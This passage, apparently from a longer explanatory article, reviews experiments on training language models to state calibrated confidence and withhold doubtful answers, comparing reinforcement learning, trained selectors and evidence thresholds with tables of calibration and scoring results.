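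The researchers then trained the same Qwen2.5 models on the same mixture of questions as before, with w = 2:

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 47% | 43% | 0.27 |
| 1.5B, after training (three runs) | 78–81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| 7B, after training (one run) | 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

Under the penalty, both models stopped answering within ten steps. The reward for correct answers could have raised accuracy by itself, so the accompanying rise in coverage is more important. The program still withheld about a fifth of the 1.5B model's answers to questions the model gets right more than 90% of the time.

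A small linear function computed the models' confidence from their internal state; the models didn't write it in words. If a model has to write the number, training can reinforce only the numbers it produces. A model that never writes "90%" gets no direct feedback on doing so, which could bring back some of the trouble with rare answers. Che and colleagues haven't tested written confidence.

### Written confidence on familiar tasks

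Damani and colleagues trained a model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, then its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each HotpotQA training question, so the model often had to answer with evidence missing. The table compares this method with other training methods on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions from other fields. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

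| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the model trained on the combined reward had an error of 0.09. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to write an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

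A program that withholds answers also needs right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from HotpotQA, the right answer had higher confidence 69% of the time after the combined training, a useful but modest improvement over the 50%, or chance, after the right-or-wrong reward. On mathematics, the separate confidence model ranked the right answer higher 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the combined training.

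Damani and colleagues also trained a model that received half a point for declining. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, but they measured this by telling it never to decline and asking it to state its confidence, which it had never learned to do. The comparison doesn't show which of the two models would make better decisions about when to decline.

Wu and colleagues first tried stating a random threshold in each training prompt, with the matching penalty. The threshold had little effect on when the model declined, and the model declined too often even at a threshold of 0, where it should always answer. They then trained Qwen3-4B to report its confidence on mathematics problems, using the averaged reward. Their training algorithm also trains a second network to predict the reward, and they tested using that network's final prediction as the confidence.

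Their published figures imply the scores below, per 100 questions, at a penalty of 1 if a program shows only the answers with at least 50% confidence. BeyondAIME is a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and SimpleQA is the set of short factual questions used in the tests of open rubrics.

| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | Score | SimpleQA accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | −37 | 6.2% | −80 |
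| Qwen3-4B, written confidence | 39.5% | 18 | 5.8% | −40 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward prediction | 38.7% | 18 | 3.1% | −73 |
| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68.0% | 40 | 43.8% | 17 |

On mathematics, using either kind of confidence raised the model's score from negative to positive. Training with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy to 36.1% but left the score at −25, so the change to a positive score came mainly from withholding wrong answers.

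Wu and colleagues emphasise that their small model gains more than GPT-5 does from using its confidence to decide when to answer. Averaged over all confidence thresholds, the small model gives about 1.5 right answers for each wrong one, up from 0.65 when it answers every question. GPT-5's ratio rises only from 2.1 to 2.6. But GPT-5 had no special training for this test, and it still gives more right answers per wrong one than the small model.

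They also trained versions that report a confidence for each step of a solution. A program can then highlight doubtful steps instead of deleting them, which would often make the solution impossible to follow. Only the final answer had a known correct value, so the researchers combined the step confidences into one number for training. Multiplying them hides overconfidence, since ten steps at 80% give a product of 11%, which may look reasonable for a wrong solution. Using the lowest confidence forces the model to give at least one step a low value. The version trained this way ranked right steps above wrong ones 79% of the time, compared with 62% before training. But at a penalty of 1, the score rose only from about 12 to 15 points per 100 steps.

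### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

A model's confidence can be far off outside the subject it was trained on. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-4B gave right answers on SimpleQA higher confidence than wrong ones 70% of the time, up from 56%, so some of the skill transferred. But it answered only 6% of the questions correctly, and its confidence was off by about 46 percentage points. Wu and colleagues call calibration a transferable skill, but at a penalty of 1, a developer who relied on it here would lose 40 points per 100 questions, compared with none for declining them all.

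The model that Damani and colleagues trained had a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets, which is much lower than the alternatives but still large. If the model reports 90% confidence in an answer that has a 69% chance of being right, a program with a threshold of 0.9 will show the answer and lose 2.1 points on average.

A low calibration error on one new subject can also be luck. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards reported 85% to 100% confidence on everything. It looked well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions because about 90% of its answers were right.

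A developer can check for one sign of overconfidence without reference answers by sampling several answers to a question that has only one right answer, then adding up the average confidence for each distinct answer. The total shouldn't be above 1. Damani and colleagues found totals close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on unfamiliar questions, so their model was sometimes confident in answers that contradicted each other.

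### Trained refusals and selected answers

The October 2026 experiments by Terven and colleagues on Qwen3-14B compared reinforcement learning to answer or decline with a separately trained selector, which decides which of the unchanged model's answers to show. The selector learned from four answers to each of 2,000 questions. These are average scores on their scale across thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85:

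| Method | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best of four kinds of reinforcement learning | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Original model's calibrated judgement of its answers | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Declining everything | 0 | 0 |

Training the model to decline removed most of the losses it had when it was only told the threshold. But on TriviaQA, with only a simple calibration and no further training, the model's own judgement scored higher than the best version trained to decline. The selector scored higher than that judgement at both thresholds, but most of its gain in coverage came at 0.85. At that threshold, the model's own judgement released only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released 20.9%, with an error rate of 11.3%.

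The selector also took less computing, with three training runs totalling 1.9 hours, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs. However, it learned from about four times as many questions, so the experiment doesn't show that selection would do better with equal training data. The extra labels alone don't explain its success, because using the same labels only to recalibrate the model's own judgement didn't improve the score.

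Terven and colleagues suggest one reason reinforcement learning struggled. If all eight replies to a question are attempts, each earns Y − t, and subtracting the group's average removes the threshold t. The model therefore learns about the threshold only from groups that contain both attempts and refusals.

NQ-Open, which neither method had used for training, was again harder. The selector ranked right answers above wrong ones 79% of the time, up from 65% for the original judgement, but still scored below declining everything. Some of this loss came from the exact-match checker, which had marked 40 right answers as wrong in a reviewed sample of 150 replies. Correcting the reviewed replies raised the selector's score from −0.012 to −0.004, too close to 0 to tell whether answering was worthwhile.

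### Thresholds on evidence

A threshold can also apply to the support for an answer. In 2022, Menick and colleagues used one in GopherCite, the system that supported its answers with word-for-word quotations. They trained a reward model on human judgements of answers and quotations, and the system declined to answer when the reward model's score was too low.

Human raters accepted 80% of GopherCite's answers to a set of factual questions and 67% of its answers to questions that needed longer explanations. When the system declined the lowest-scoring third of questions, these rates rose to 90% and 80%. At a penalty of 3, that would raise the total from 20 to 40 points per 100 factual questions, and from −32 to 13 points per 100 questions needing explanations. But a high score for an answer meant only that it was plausible and supported, and a quotation can support a false claim, as the newspaper's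 prediction that the bridge would open in 1931 did.

Trained confidence has the same weakness, because the model learns to report its chance of passing the check. The earlier checker accepts 80% of true answers and 10% of false ones, so an assistant that is certain to be right about when the bridge opened should report 80% confidence. With a threshold of 90%, the program would never show its answer.

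The developer can fix this without retraining. An answer with a 90% chance of being true has a 73% chance of passing this checker, so the developer can set the cutoff at 0.73 to keep only answers that are at least 90% likely to be true. This requires an estimate of the checker's error rates for each topic. If a poor estimate leads the program to withhold good answers, a better one can restore them, because the model still produces them. A model that learned to decline under a penalty of 9 would have stopped producing them.

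### Confidence or commitment?

A model's reported confidence may track whether it will stand by an answer more closely than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this by having a model answer a question and rate its confidence, without telling it what would come next. The model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know".

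Kumaran found that the confidence that models reported predicted their later choice better than it predicted whether they were right. If confidence reflected only the chance of being right, it should predict both about equally well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, confidence stated in words typically scored 0.13 higher at predicting the choice than at predicting correctness, and numerical confidence scored 0.20 higher, in four models that don't reason at length, including GPT-4o. The typical difference was only 0.02 for the probabilities that the models gave to the answer options. Those probabilities also predicted correctness better, scoring 0.62 to 0.80, while reported confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern in reported confidence.

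This difference could appear even if a model's confidence were only an imperfect estimate of the truth. If the model declines whenever its confidence is below some cutoff, its confidence will predict that choice very well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of reported confidence that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the later choice, but predicted correctness barely better than chance.

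A program that filters answers by such a number would mostly repeat the model's own choice of when to decline, including its mistakes. But Kumaran tested released models without training their confidence against graded answers. Damani and colleagues did train confidence this way, which improved the ranking of right answers over wrong ones from chance to 69%. Running Kumaran's test on a model trained this way would show whether the training changes what the number measures or only improves it slightly.

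Using the model's internal probabilities instead doesn't always help. Damani and colleagues found that the probability of the written answer ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than trained confidence did (72% compared with 69%), but ranked answers on unfamiliar datasets worse (60% compared with 68%). The probabilities were also far too high, because the model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning and then wrote it down with near certainty.

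### Choosing the threshold

Someone still has to decide how sure the assistant must be before it answers, and the harm of a wrong answer is still the best guide. But this threshold is easier to change than a training penalty. If a hospital discovers that colleagues catch fewer wrong doses than it thought, it can raise the threshold the same day.

Training on the Brier score may not make stated confidence accurate enough for such strict thresholds. The score averages over all thresholds, and those above 0.99 make up only 1% of that average. If the nurse's assistant has a 95% chance of being right but reports 99.5%, its expected Brier loss rises by just 0.002. But at a penalty of 100, showing that dose loses about four points on average.

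Wu and colleagues tried a reward that gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Their published results imply that, averaged over all thresholds, this reward led to more right answers per wrong one than equal weighting did on two of three sets of mathematics problems, and fewer on the third. They used a different training algorithm for this version, which could also explain the differences. We also can't tell much from an average over all thresholds about performance at thresholds above 0.99.

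The hospital therefore needs to test the answers that pass its threshold. It needs a random sample of about 300 with no errors to be 95% sure that at least 99% of such answers are right.
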